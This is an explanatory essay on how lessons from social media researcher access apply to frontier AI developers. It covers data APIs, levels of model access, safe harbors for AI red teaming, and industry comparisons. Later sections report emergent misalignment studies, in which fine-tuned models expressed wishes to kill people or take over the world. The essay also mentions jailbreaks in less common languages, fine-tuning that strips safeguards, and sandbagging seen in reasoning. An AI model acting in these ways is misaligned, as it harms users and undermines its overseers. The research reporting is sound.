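# How far the lessons of social media researcher access apply to frontier AI developers

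## Researcher access on social media and at AI companies

Researcher access means giving people outside a technology company the data, systems or records they need to study its products. On social media this has mostly meant data, such as posts, comments and view counts, while at AI companies it mostly means access to the models themselves. Social media companies opened a good deal of data to outsiders from 2006 on, then withdrew much of it between 2018 and 2024. Frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, are now deciding what outsiders may examine and on what conditions.

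A hypothetical psychologist wants to know whether recommendation feeds, the streams of posts that a platform's software picks for each user, harm teenagers. Later she asks the same question about chatbots. In both cases she wants to know what the teenager saw, why the software produced it, and how the teenager fared afterwards.

### Social media from 2006 to 2026

For years, a social media researcher's main tool would have been an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program request data or computation from another. Twitter opened a public API in 2006, shortly after its launch. Bastos (2025), in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, describes what researchers could do with it and its successors. They could keep a connection open to receive every new public tweet matching their keywords, as long as the matches stayed below 1 percent of all tweets. They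 could also publish the ID numbers of the tweets they had used, so that colleagues could fetch the same posts and compare. The last interface Twitter built for scholars, the Academic API, gave access to the full archive of past tweets, except those that users or the company had removed.

Twitter's generous data access influenced which platforms researchers studied. *Better Access* (Abdo, Holan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of papers in ten leading journals from 2017 to 2021. Nearly half of the studies relied on Twitter data alone, although Twitter had fewer users than the other major platforms.

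Facebook had always given less access, and it restricted access further in 2018. That March, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. On April 4, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), responded with nine changes in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* and estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Any app had been able to read the posts and comments on any Facebook Page, but new apps now needed Facebook's approval. Apps also lost access to the guest lists of events and the member lists of groups. In a notice to developers, Facebook (2018) added that apps already using the Events and Groups interfaces would lose access the same day.

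Schroepfer did not mention researchers, who often used the same interfaces as commercial developers. The leak had run through an interface of this kind, so the company did have a problem to fix. But the media scholar Axel Bruns, in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse* (2026), calls the scandal a "convenient excuse" for the platforms to cut off independent scrutiny.

Twitter stayed open to researchers for another five years. Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022, and on February 2, 2023 it announced that free use of the API would end a week later. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Musk's reason was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". According to an email to developers quoted in Computing's *Twitter confirms*, a basic tier at $100 a month would replace the earlier levels, including Academic Research. The basic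 tier let a researcher collect 10,000 tweets a month. Researchers writing in Nieman Lab calculated that this was 0.3 percent of what a researcher could previously collect free in a single day.

*The Data Transparency Crisis*, by NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), and colleagues at Cambridge, uses a well-known 2018 study of how true and false news spreads to show how the cost of Twitter data has risen. The study used about 14.5 million tweets, a number academics could collect for free until February 2023. After that, they needed an enterprise plan at $42,500 a month. Under the pay-per-use prices that X (formerly Twitter) introduced in 2026, the same tweets would cost about $72,500, and collecting them would take more than seven months because of a cap of two million posts a month.

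Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed the other mainstay, CrowdTangle, the following year. The tool let users follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which ones spread. Facebook had bought it in 2016 and widened academics' access in 2019. According to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024), Meta spent several years limiting CrowdTangle and stopped taking new users before shutting it down on August 14, 2024. The European Commission and a bipartisan group of American lawmakers had warned against losing it, especially around elections. In its notice *CrowdTangle* (2024), Meta directed researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it said it had designed to meet new data-sharing rules and its own privacy and security standards.

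AI gave the platforms another reason to restrict access to their data, because developers of language models wanted human writing to train on and the platforms had it in bulk. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) argues that platforms restricted their data or priced it out of reach partly to keep an advantage in AI. Sociologists and companies assembling training data can use the same interface, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which of the two a platform means to stop.

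Researcher access programs, in which a company gives data to people it approves, have mostly replaced the open interfaces. The Meta Content Library is one example in 2026. Applicants must belong to a university or to a nonprofit whose main work is research, which excludes commercial newsrooms that once used CrowdTangle. CASD, a French data centre, independently reviews each application in two to three weeks, and Meta then takes about as long to process it. Since December 2025, the University of Michigan's social media archive has sent applicants to Meta's own portal (SOMAR, 2026). Approved researchers work inside a closed computing environment and cannot take individual records out of it. Meta's environment is free, while Michigan's costs $371 a month, plus $1,000 for setup for new users. Meta does not ask to review manuscripts that rest on the library alone, so the program is less restrictive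 on that point than its critics might suggest.

Application requirements vary by platform. Scott and Seiling counted 53 questions on Meta's application form and 11 required fields on X's. Platforms decide most applications within one or two months, but some applicants have waited more than 200 days. TikTok accepts only researchers based in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Economic Area. In a 2024 survey of more than 100 researchers, cited by Abdo and colleagues, over half had abandoned projects because they could not get data.

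YouTube and Bluesky kept usable public interfaces open into 2026. NetLab UFRJ's *Social Media Data Transparency Index*, which covers 15 platforms in Brazil, the EU and the UK, gave both platforms its top rating for their public APIs in all three places. It rated Meta's access to user posts "Negligible" everywhere. The scale favours data that researchers can download to their own machines, so a locked environment almost inevitably scores badly, whatever data it contains.

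Researchers who fail to get approval, or do not want to depend on it, can scrape, using software to copy what a website displays, or ask users to donate their own data. Both methods carry risk. X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok all forbid scraping in their terms, and Facebook suspended the accounts of the New York University team behind the Ad Observatory, which collected political ads from volunteers' browsers. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers data. In most other places, companies can end or narrow access at will.

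### What a platform knows about a teenager's feed

Our psychologist would have had trouble even in the open years. Public interfaces supplied public posts, but not the list of posts that Instagram showed a particular fourteen-year-old on a particular night, which matters more for her question.

Researchers at Born in Bradford, a large British health research programme, can ask children how much time they spend online each day, but cannot tell from the answers what the children see there. Megan Wood describes this problem in the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026). Young people could donate their data, which European law entitles them to move between companies, but Wood calls the platforms' handling of such access opaque and discretionary.

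The company, by contrast, has the viewing records, the ranking software and the ability to run experiments on its own users. Outsiders learn about the results largely through leaks and lawsuits. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published parts of internal Facebook presentations, including a finding that 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. This finding relies on girls' own reports about times when they already felt bad, so it cannot by itself show what the feed caused.

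Meta ran something like an experiment in 2020. In the study, named Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the research. Biometric Update reports that a Meta spokesman said this was because the method was flawed, and that he accused critics of quoting selectively. He may be right about the method, but a psychologist would need to see the study's design and data to judge.

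Another internal Meta study examined content about bodies that was sensitive but broke no rules. Oman Observer reported that Meta's existing moderation tools missed 98.5 percent of the content its researchers had flagged. Meta had designed those tools to catch rule violations, not borderline material, and the researchers called the result unsurprising because work on new detection algorithms had only just begun. A notice on the document prohibited sharing it inside or outside the company without permission.

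The most complete public collection of such work accompanies After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, which argues that social media harms adolescents. The collection lists 31 internal Meta studies, all of which became public through whistleblowers or litigation. Nobody outside Meta can say whether they resemble the studies that never leaked.

The need for researcher access is ongoing. In August 2026 Meta agreed to set default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, subject to court approval. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to establish independently whether these measures work. Meta is currently best placed to assess them.

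### Levels of access to an AI model

The psychologist might instead study a chatbot. The model behind it is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model's output is useful. Whoever holds the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. Everyone else sends text to the developer's computers and reads the reply, which is called query access. Here, "deep access" means any access beyond queries.

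The shallowest level of access is the product itself. A researcher can open a test account, write what an unhappy fifteen-year-old might write, and record the replies. She could also use test accounts to study a social media feed, but she would need many of them, and software to copy what each one displays. With a chatbot, a single account and some patience will produce evidence. However, she cannot tell which part of the product shaped a reply. A commercial chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, filters, a memory of earlier chats and sometimes an age check, and the developer can change any of these overnight.

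An API removes much of what the product adds to the model. A researcher can send the same message a thousand times, change only the age the user mentions, and count how often the advice is dangerous. These tests are less realistic, since teenagers use the product and not the bare model. Much testing of both products and models is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, aimed at particular safeguards, from sessions in which specialists try out realistic tasks and judge how much the model helps.

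Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A researcher could use it to test how easily a firm building a "companion" app might train away a model's caution about self-harm. When the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the altered weights stay on its machines. Researchers need equipment and expertise as well as permission. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to review the method but not to repeat the experiment, saying that few organizations beyond the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise to do so.

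Many current models also write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often show users a summary and keep the raw text private. The raw text could help the psychologist, since it might mention the user's likely age just before the model gives advice unfit for a child. OpenAI has let several outside organizations read its models' raw reasoning because some behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming on a test, may not be visible anywhere else.

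A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each word. She can also keep one version fixed for years and let a colleague rerun every test on it. Anyone with the necessary hardware can do this with an open-weight model, but developers do not publish the weights of closed models.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher might find the stage at which a model began to agree with whatever a distressed user wrote. The training records (the data, ratings of answers and logs) could then help explain why. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test a developer's models or safety practices, query early checkpoints and, in some cases, versions with fewer safeguards. This gives evaluators much less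 information than the training records would. The evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

The deepest level of access is to staff and internal systems, including the engineers who made the choices, the documents they wrote and the tools they use to monitor the product in use. A leak shows why this level matters. Abdo and colleagues list the disclosure of Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, which had allowed "sensual" chats with children, according to the headline of the news report they cite. A tester with an account could have caught a chatbot flirting with a supposed child, but she could not have learned from the replies that company rules permitted it.

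| Level | Who has it in late 2026 | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Anyone with an account, within age and country limits | The developer, by closing the account or changing the product |
| API | Paying customers, and researchers with free credits | The developer, by closing the account or retiring the model |
| Fine-tuning | Customers, for models the developer chooses to offer; anyone with the hardware, for open-weight models | The developer, where it runs the service; nobody, for a downloaded model |
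| Raw reasoning text | Selected evaluators; anyone who runs an open-weight model that produces it | The developer, for closed models |
| Weights | The developer, for closed models; anyone, for open-weight models | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, though the developer can keep its next model closed |
| Checkpoints and training records | The developer; selected evaluators may query some checkpoints | The developer |
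| Staff and internal systems | Employees, and a few embedded evaluators, whose own staff work inside the developer's offices and systems | The developer |

AI companies have begun running their own access programs. In July 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI Will Provide Free AI Models To Select Researchers*, reported would start with 10,000 participants. Judging by its name, the program gives researchers free use of the product, the shallowest level of access in the table. Deep access goes to far fewer people and, at OpenAI, mainly to specialists in dangers other than mental health. The company's examples of independent evaluation are biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' aims. On mental health, it names advisory groups, including an Expert Council on Well-Being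 and AI. A psychologist studying teenagers would probably be limited to the API.

An outside researcher could learn a great deal about an AI company's model but very little about its users. Posts on a social network are often public, so researchers could at least count them with CrowdTangle. Chatbot conversations are private, and only the developer has them in bulk. It also has whatever it has inferred about users' ages, its records of who came back after a bad night, and the results of any trial in which it gave some users a warmer or more cautious version. Teenagers could donate their own chats, but this would leave the same gaps as data donation on social media. Some companies publish summaries of how people use their models, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, but the company decides what to count. Abdo and colleagues call researchers' access to language models "mixed".

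Social media companies withdrew much of researchers' access after researchers had come to depend on it. Researchers dispute some of the companies' reasons, and some of the withdrawals hurt the companies' critics. Which of these patterns should we expect from frontier AI developers, given that outsiders can query the models directly, some weights are public, and AI companies have different secrets to protect?

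## Arguments for and against the comparison

Comparing AI developers with social media companies is useful only if the comparison could turn out to be wrong. This section therefore lists six lessons from social media and, for each, what would count against it at an AI developer. Most of the examples come from a 2022 white paper by the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, and from *Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen, 2024).

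1. Companies withdraw voluntary access when it becomes costly. After reporters used CrowdTangle for a run of unflattering stories, the Facebook executive Nick Clegg complained that "our own tools" were helping journalists "consolidate the wrong narrative", and Facebook broke up the team behind the tool. AI developers would be an exception if they kept access open through some bad headlines of their own.
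2. A company's stated reason may be a pretext, meaning that something else moved the decision. Facebook said it suspended New York University's Ad Observatory team to protect privacy, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC answered that it welcomed such research. An AI developer's reasons would look more honest if it applied them equally to friends and critics, and opened access once someone had solved the stated problem.
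3. Companies penalize critics. The dispute with the Ad Observatory was over a browser plug-in, but the suspension also cut the researchers off from CrowdTangle and from Facebook's own ad data. This lesson would fail if AI developers suspended their critics no more often than other users who broke the same rules.
4. The company selects who studies what. In Social Science One, a partnership with academics announced in 2018, Facebook controlled the data and delivered only a fraction of what it had promised. The counterexample would be a developer that let an outside body choose the researchers and let the researchers choose the questions.
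5. Evidence that the company supplies may be incomplete or wrong. Facebook's supposedly comprehensive library of political ads missed tens of thousands of them. In 2021 the company also admitted major errors in the Social Science One data, which affected several papers. Repeated independent checks that matched an AI developer's figures would count against this one.
6. Legal duties help, slowly and in part. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and in early 2024 it had still not settled the procedure for giving researchers data. A law could prove this lesson wrong in either direction, by changing nothing or by opening everything at once.

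Nearly all of these examples involve Facebook, and the Knight Institute was itself involved, since it represented the New York University researchers in their dispute. The lessons may describe Facebook better than the industry as a whole, although Twitter's price rises do fit the first lesson.

### How the safe harbor proposal reached AI

Facebook's terms of service forbade scraping and accounts created for research. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked the company to add an exception for journalism and research that served the public and respected users' privacy. Facebook considered the request for months and refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

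The institute's 2022 white paper included a draft bill for a safe harbor that would have protected good-faith research by barring lawsuits and prosecutions over the collection of public posts and information about ads. To qualify, a project had to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and its researchers had to take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, avoid burdening the platform, and keep the data away from government agencies. Researchers didn't need credentials, so a blogger could claim the protection as well as a professor. Three senators copied the text almost verbatim into their own draft bill, and a Senate bill in the 117th U.S. Congress (2021–2023) devoted a section to the safe harbor.

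The draft stopped companies from suing but still let them put up technical barriers. This was tolerable on social media, where posts were often public and researchers could usually get around barriers meant for much larger commercial scrapers.

With AI, protecting researchers only from lawsuits would leave a serious gap, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) recognized when they borrowed the idea in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The leading models required an account, and only the person who asked a question saw the answer, so a company could end a study by closing an account, without going to court. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises: a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against suspension. In a summary that the Knight Institute published on its website, they describe the legal safe harbor as similar to the institute's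 own proposal.

Their argument starts from the number of users. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million a week, and a company's own safety staff may be too few and too alike to foresee how so many people will use a model. There is good evidence for the next premise, that outsiders find flaws the staff missed. Independent researchers had shown that requests in less common languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and that customers could remove safeguards by fine-tuning models through the companies' own APIs.

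The companies' terms nevertheless forbade much of this work. Companies write them to deter criminals, but they also cover researchers who defeat a safeguard in order to report it. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

They infer that fear of suspension or a lawsuit keeps people from doing useful research. This premise is much harder to check because it rests on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors concede that these left out anyone who was too afraid to start. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, which suggests that some of the fear may have been greater than the risk warranted.

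Longpre and colleagues think the companies' own researcher access programs could not fill the gap. Applicants with contacts at a company seemed to do better, and others might never hear back. The paper's company-by-company comparison shows that existing legal protections mostly covered traditional security problems, such as break-ins to accounts. They would usually not have covered a psychologist testing what a chatbot tells an unhappy fifteen-year-old.

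The last premise is that someone can tell good faith from bad at a reasonable cost, which Facebook denied in 2018. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals after a suspension. Researchers would report flaws to the company first and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

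The comparison between social media and AI seems weakest on the harm that a malicious user could do. Someone who scrapes social media in bad faith copies posts that were mostly public already, but someone who uses an AI model in bad faith may learn how to make a weapon, and no later ruling on their intentions can undo that. An AI company therefore has a better reason than Facebook had to require approval in advance. But if the company grants the approval, it is again choosing who examines it. Letting universities choose helps, unless the company works only with universities it likes, a risk the authors acknowledge. They also say that their proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments, including the risk of misuse.

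The case for a safe harbor depends only modestly on the history of social media. That history gives a reason to expect that companies will use the powers their terms give them, but someone who rejects the comparison could still accept every other premise and want a safe harbor. The comparison also raises a question about the remedy, because Longpre and colleagues ask for voluntary commitments, and the first lesson of social media is that companies take those back. A published promise not to sue is probably harder to take back than a data feed, at least for research already done. The early response was also better than Facebook's. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the scope remained somewhat ambiguous.

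Appel (2024) makes a broader case for the comparison in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*. She compares chatbots and social media on 21 features and finds that they share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to them, moderate content, and hide how their software makes decisions. She treats most of the differences as matters of degree and recommends that AI regulation include adequately staffed and funded researcher access, with lasting API access and permission to publish.

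One similarity on Appel's list, that both media fade into the background when nobody is using them, has no bearing on whether a company will give a critic access. A difference she finds in moderation matters more. When a platform removes a post, its author can usually see that it has gone, but a chatbot's developer shapes the answer before the user sees it, so the user may never know what is missing. This makes outside study of chatbots more necessary without making companies more willing to allow it.

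### An incentive example with invented numbers

A simple formula can show how willingness might come and go. Suppose a company grants access when

V > pL + S + K

V is what the company gains from granting access, including goodwill and relief from public pressure. The chance that researchers publish a damaging finding is p, and the company loses L if they do. Keeping data or models secure costs S, and running the program costs K. All the numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

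Let V = 10, p = 0.2, L = 30, S = 2 and K = 1. The expected loss from a damaging finding is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so access costs the company 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. This is less than the 10 it gains, so it grants access.

Now public attention moves elsewhere and V falls to 8. The company ends the program, although the researchers did nothing wrong and the program still costs 9. If a new law then imposes a penalty of 5 for refusing access, granting it is worth 8 + 5 = 13 to the company, and the program returns. The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the company expects to pay it only one time in ten, it adds 0.5 to the value of granting access, for a total of 8.5, which is still less than the cost.

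The company can also make access worthwhile by choosing its researchers. Suppose it admits only those with a 5 percent chance of publishing something damaging. The expected loss falls to 1.5 and the total cost to 4.5, so the program is worth keeping even at V = 8. The right to remove findings from a report would also lower the expected loss, by reducing L. Suspending one critic might reduce p if it frightened the others.

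The example also shows why pretexts are hard to prove. When the company closes the program at V = 8, it can say that security costs were decisive. This is partly true, because without them access would cost 7 and the program would survive. But the change that led to the closure was in public pressure, since security costs stayed the same. An outsider who sees only the announcement cannot tell which explanation is fairer.

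Real companies do not know these numbers, and their managers disagree about them. Still, the formula suggests that companies could follow the social media pattern without being particularly hostile to research. It also shows where AI developers might differ, because some of the numbers could be very different for them.

### What differs at an AI company

The biggest difference is that AI companies sell access to their models. Facebook made its money from advertising, and its data feed for academics was a sideline. An AI company runs its API for paying customers anyway, so a researcher who uses it adds almost nothing to K, and very little to S if she sees only what any customer sees. With both at zero, V only has to exceed 6 in the example, so access continues when V falls from 10 to 8. If deep access creates a real chance that someone copies the weights, S might be 10 instead of 2, and V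 would have to exceed 17.

Selling access does not guarantee it to any particular person, though. Twitter also sold access, but at prices most academics could not afford, and an AI company can suspend one customer while still serving millions of others.

Researchers also depend on whoever supplies their models and computing power, even when the supplier is friendly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In one of the joint tests, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. Across the cases, evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the resources behind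 them never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definitions, which count dependence on a supplier who can withdraw its resources as a loss of independence and, for the same reason, class free credits from a company as only partial control. Even so, the study is a useful warning against assuming that evaluators who take part in a test also control it.

AI companies may also need outsiders in a way that Facebook never did. They make safety claims that customers cannot check, and few people fully trust a company's assessment of itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that credible outside audits would help developers win government and business customers, give insurers the data to price their risks, and supply evidence of reasonable care if something went wrong. Some insurers have excluded AI harms from their policies.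 Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. All of this raises V.

Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems, so they stand to benefit from the demand they predict. The benefits to developers also depend on who does the testing. An insurer wants a recognized auditor with a contract, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. A psychologist whose research on teenagers might embarrass the company offers it much less. The need for outside testing may therefore keep access open while letting the company decide who gets it.

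The third difference is in what the companies have reason to keep secret. Social media companies mainly cited users' privacy and the commercial value of their data and ranking software as reasons to limit access. AI developers have the same concerns, but they also hold model weights that a thief could run and details of safeguards that an attacker could use. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, and note that developers already withhold some information about how their models might help someone build biological or chemical weapons.

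We should therefore expect AI companies to be sincere more often than social media companies when they refuse access. But a real secret also makes a better pretext, because outsiders cannot easily dismiss it. Even Facebook's privacy reasons sometimes had independent support. Morten and colleagues note that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, shared some of the company's concerns about Social Science One.

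### Three rival comparisons

Like social media, the clinical trial, software security and financial auditing industries have had to decide how much outsiders may see. Their experiences suggest different futures for AI.

Morten and colleagues chose clinical trials as a model for social media because the data are private and commercially valuable. Until the 1990s and 2000s, drug companies could publish flattering results and keep the rest secret. Scandals over hidden harms led Congress to pass a law in 2007 that made companies post the methods and summary results of many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Industry groups warned that this would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation, and the medical device lobby said it would be an unconstitutional taking of property. No company sued over the rules, and Morten and colleagues report no real harm to privacy or innovation.

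Compliance has been patchy. About 78 percent of the trials that had to report results had done so by late 2023, and experts estimated in 2021 that fewer than half reported on time. The detailed rules took effect only in 2017, ten years after the law. Still, by 2022 the site held more than 51,000 sets of results, about half of which had never appeared in the published literature. Morten and colleagues give much of the credit to the agencies that check the data, help people use them and enforce the law. Anyone can see the summary results, but only approved researchers can get individual patients' records, under strict conditions.

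If AI follows the path of clinical trials, secrecy will last until a scandal, and then a law will force companies to share much of what they had called too sensitive. The social media comparison makes us suspicious of companies' objections, whereas the clinical trial comparison suggests that many objections can be sincere and still turn out to be manageable. But disclosure was easier to regulate for drugs, because companies already needed official approval to sell them and trials measure fairly standard things, such as whether a tumour shrank. It is much less obvious what a standard summary of an AI model's training would contain.

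Software security gives more reason than social media to hope that companies will accept outside research without a disclosure law. Software companies once threatened and sued researchers who exposed flaws in their products. Many now pay researchers through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, or hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Companies had a strong reason to accept this research, since criminals would look for the same flaws whether or not researchers did.

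If this comparison holds, AI companies would be expected to become friendlier to critics over time, at least to those who find ways around a model's safeguards. Fixing a security flaw usually improves the product, so the company is glad to have the fix. But a company may not want to act on a finding that teenagers grow attached to its chatbot if that attachment is also what brings them back. The same company could therefore welcome security researchers and shut out psychologists. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that most legal protections covered only traditional security research, which fits this prediction.

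Financial auditing is the closest parallel to deep access. Auditors read a company's private records and publish an opinion on whether its accounts are credible. Companies rarely try to shut them out, because investors and the law demand an audit. Problems tend to arise when auditors get too close to the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a great deal to lose by upsetting Enron. Audits in general also have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

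If the AI industry followed this auditing model, a few evaluators would have deep and lasting access. The main worry would be whether they were tough enough, more than whether they might lose access. Other researchers would gain little, because auditors publish their conclusions but not the records they examined.

A hypothetical case shows how much the four comparisons differ. In it, an outside tester finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice to teenagers, and the company's own records show that the company knew.

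| If the AI company behaves like | What it does next | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| A social media company | Restricts the tester's access, citing privacy or security | What the tester has already published, and perhaps a leak |
| A drug company with a legal duty to report | Files a standard summary, possibly late | The main results, but no individual conversations |
| A software company with a bug bounty | Pays the tester, fixes the flaw and asks for a delay before publication | The flaw, once there is a fix, but not that the company knew |
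| A company under financial audit | Shows the records to its auditor | The auditor's opinion, which may be too kind |

One company could behave in several of these ways at once. It might pay for reports of security flaws and let in an auditor to reassure its insurer, but refuse to show a psychologist what its chatbot had told teenagers.

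## Experiments on what outsiders can learn from queries and open weights

Two differences between AI models and social media should help outsiders most. Anyone with an account can query a commercial model, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight one. If outsiders can find most of what matters in these two ways, they lose much less when a company closes its researcher access program.

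Querying AI models has precedents in social media research, which never relied entirely on the platforms' permission. Researchers also set up test accounts, scraped pages and asked volunteers to share what their browsers displayed. But they have more control when they experiment on an AI model. A social media feed depends on the account's history, its friends and what other people posted that hour, so no two test accounts see quite the same feed. Through an API, a researcher can hold everything constant except the one detail she is testing. She can also train some models further and observe the effects, which platforms did not let outsiders do with their ranking software.

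### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, outside researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to discover something about GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, that OpenAI's researchers later called surprising.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn the user about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones.

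To check whether any fine-tuning would have done this, the team trained another copy of GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. Neither did a copy trained on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for a computer security class. Apparently the flaws led to misalignment only when the assistant slipped them in unasked.

The model misbehaved about 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed before the experiment. The lower figure better indicates how common the effect was. Betley and colleagues also found a weaker effect in open-weight models.

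OpenAI followed up on the discovery rather than treating it as an attack. Its researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it and got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects. They then looked inside GPT-4o for a cause, which no outsider could have done.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many "features", each of which may correspond to a recognizable concept. Of its 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 that had become much more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehavior. Ten stood out, and the one with the strongest effect seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned,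 while suppressing it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. The researchers could also reverse the misalignment by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

Outsiders had made the discovery through an API, and the developer had explained it using deep access. A year later, other outsiders tested that explanation on open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked inside four such models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a public training corpus for text that matched these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

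### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Open weights also let outsiders find out how general the effect was. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed them. One model wrote "end the friendship" after being trained on secure code, but when trained on insecure code instead, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

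The researchers confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it in both of two training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and a model that size needs several specialized chips just to run. A university lab that could afford only small models might have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless.

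The researchers also saved copies of the open-weight models during fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. They could not try this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's service did not provide intermediate checkpoints. Instead, they trained it at 3 percent of the default learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. This supports their view that the problem comes largely from training for too long, at least with code. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and much earlier in training. That is less surprising, since bad medical advice is already close to the harms their test measures.

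Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained one 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of this quick recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on how suddenly it comes and goes.

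Newer models may be less vulnerable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found that the two most recent were the least vulnerable, although the other six did not rank strictly by age. All eight also became less coherent after fine-tuning, so some of the apparently malicious output may result from general damage to the model.

Outsiders can still run a weaker version of the experiment on closed models by putting harmful examples in the prompt instead of the training data. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to broader questions in 40.6 percent of 32 trials when the prompt framed harmful financial content as demonstrations to follow, but in none when the prompt presented the content as a document. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave no misaligned answers under either framing, though a model that fails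 several percent of the time could show no failures in so few trials.

OpenAI is phasing out the fine-tuning service used to make the original discovery. According to the company's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model were barred from starting as of May 7, 2026. In July the company also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start no new training after January 6, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision on the page. A new team could not repeat the GPT-4o experiment through the same service today, although it could repeat the open-weight part at any time.

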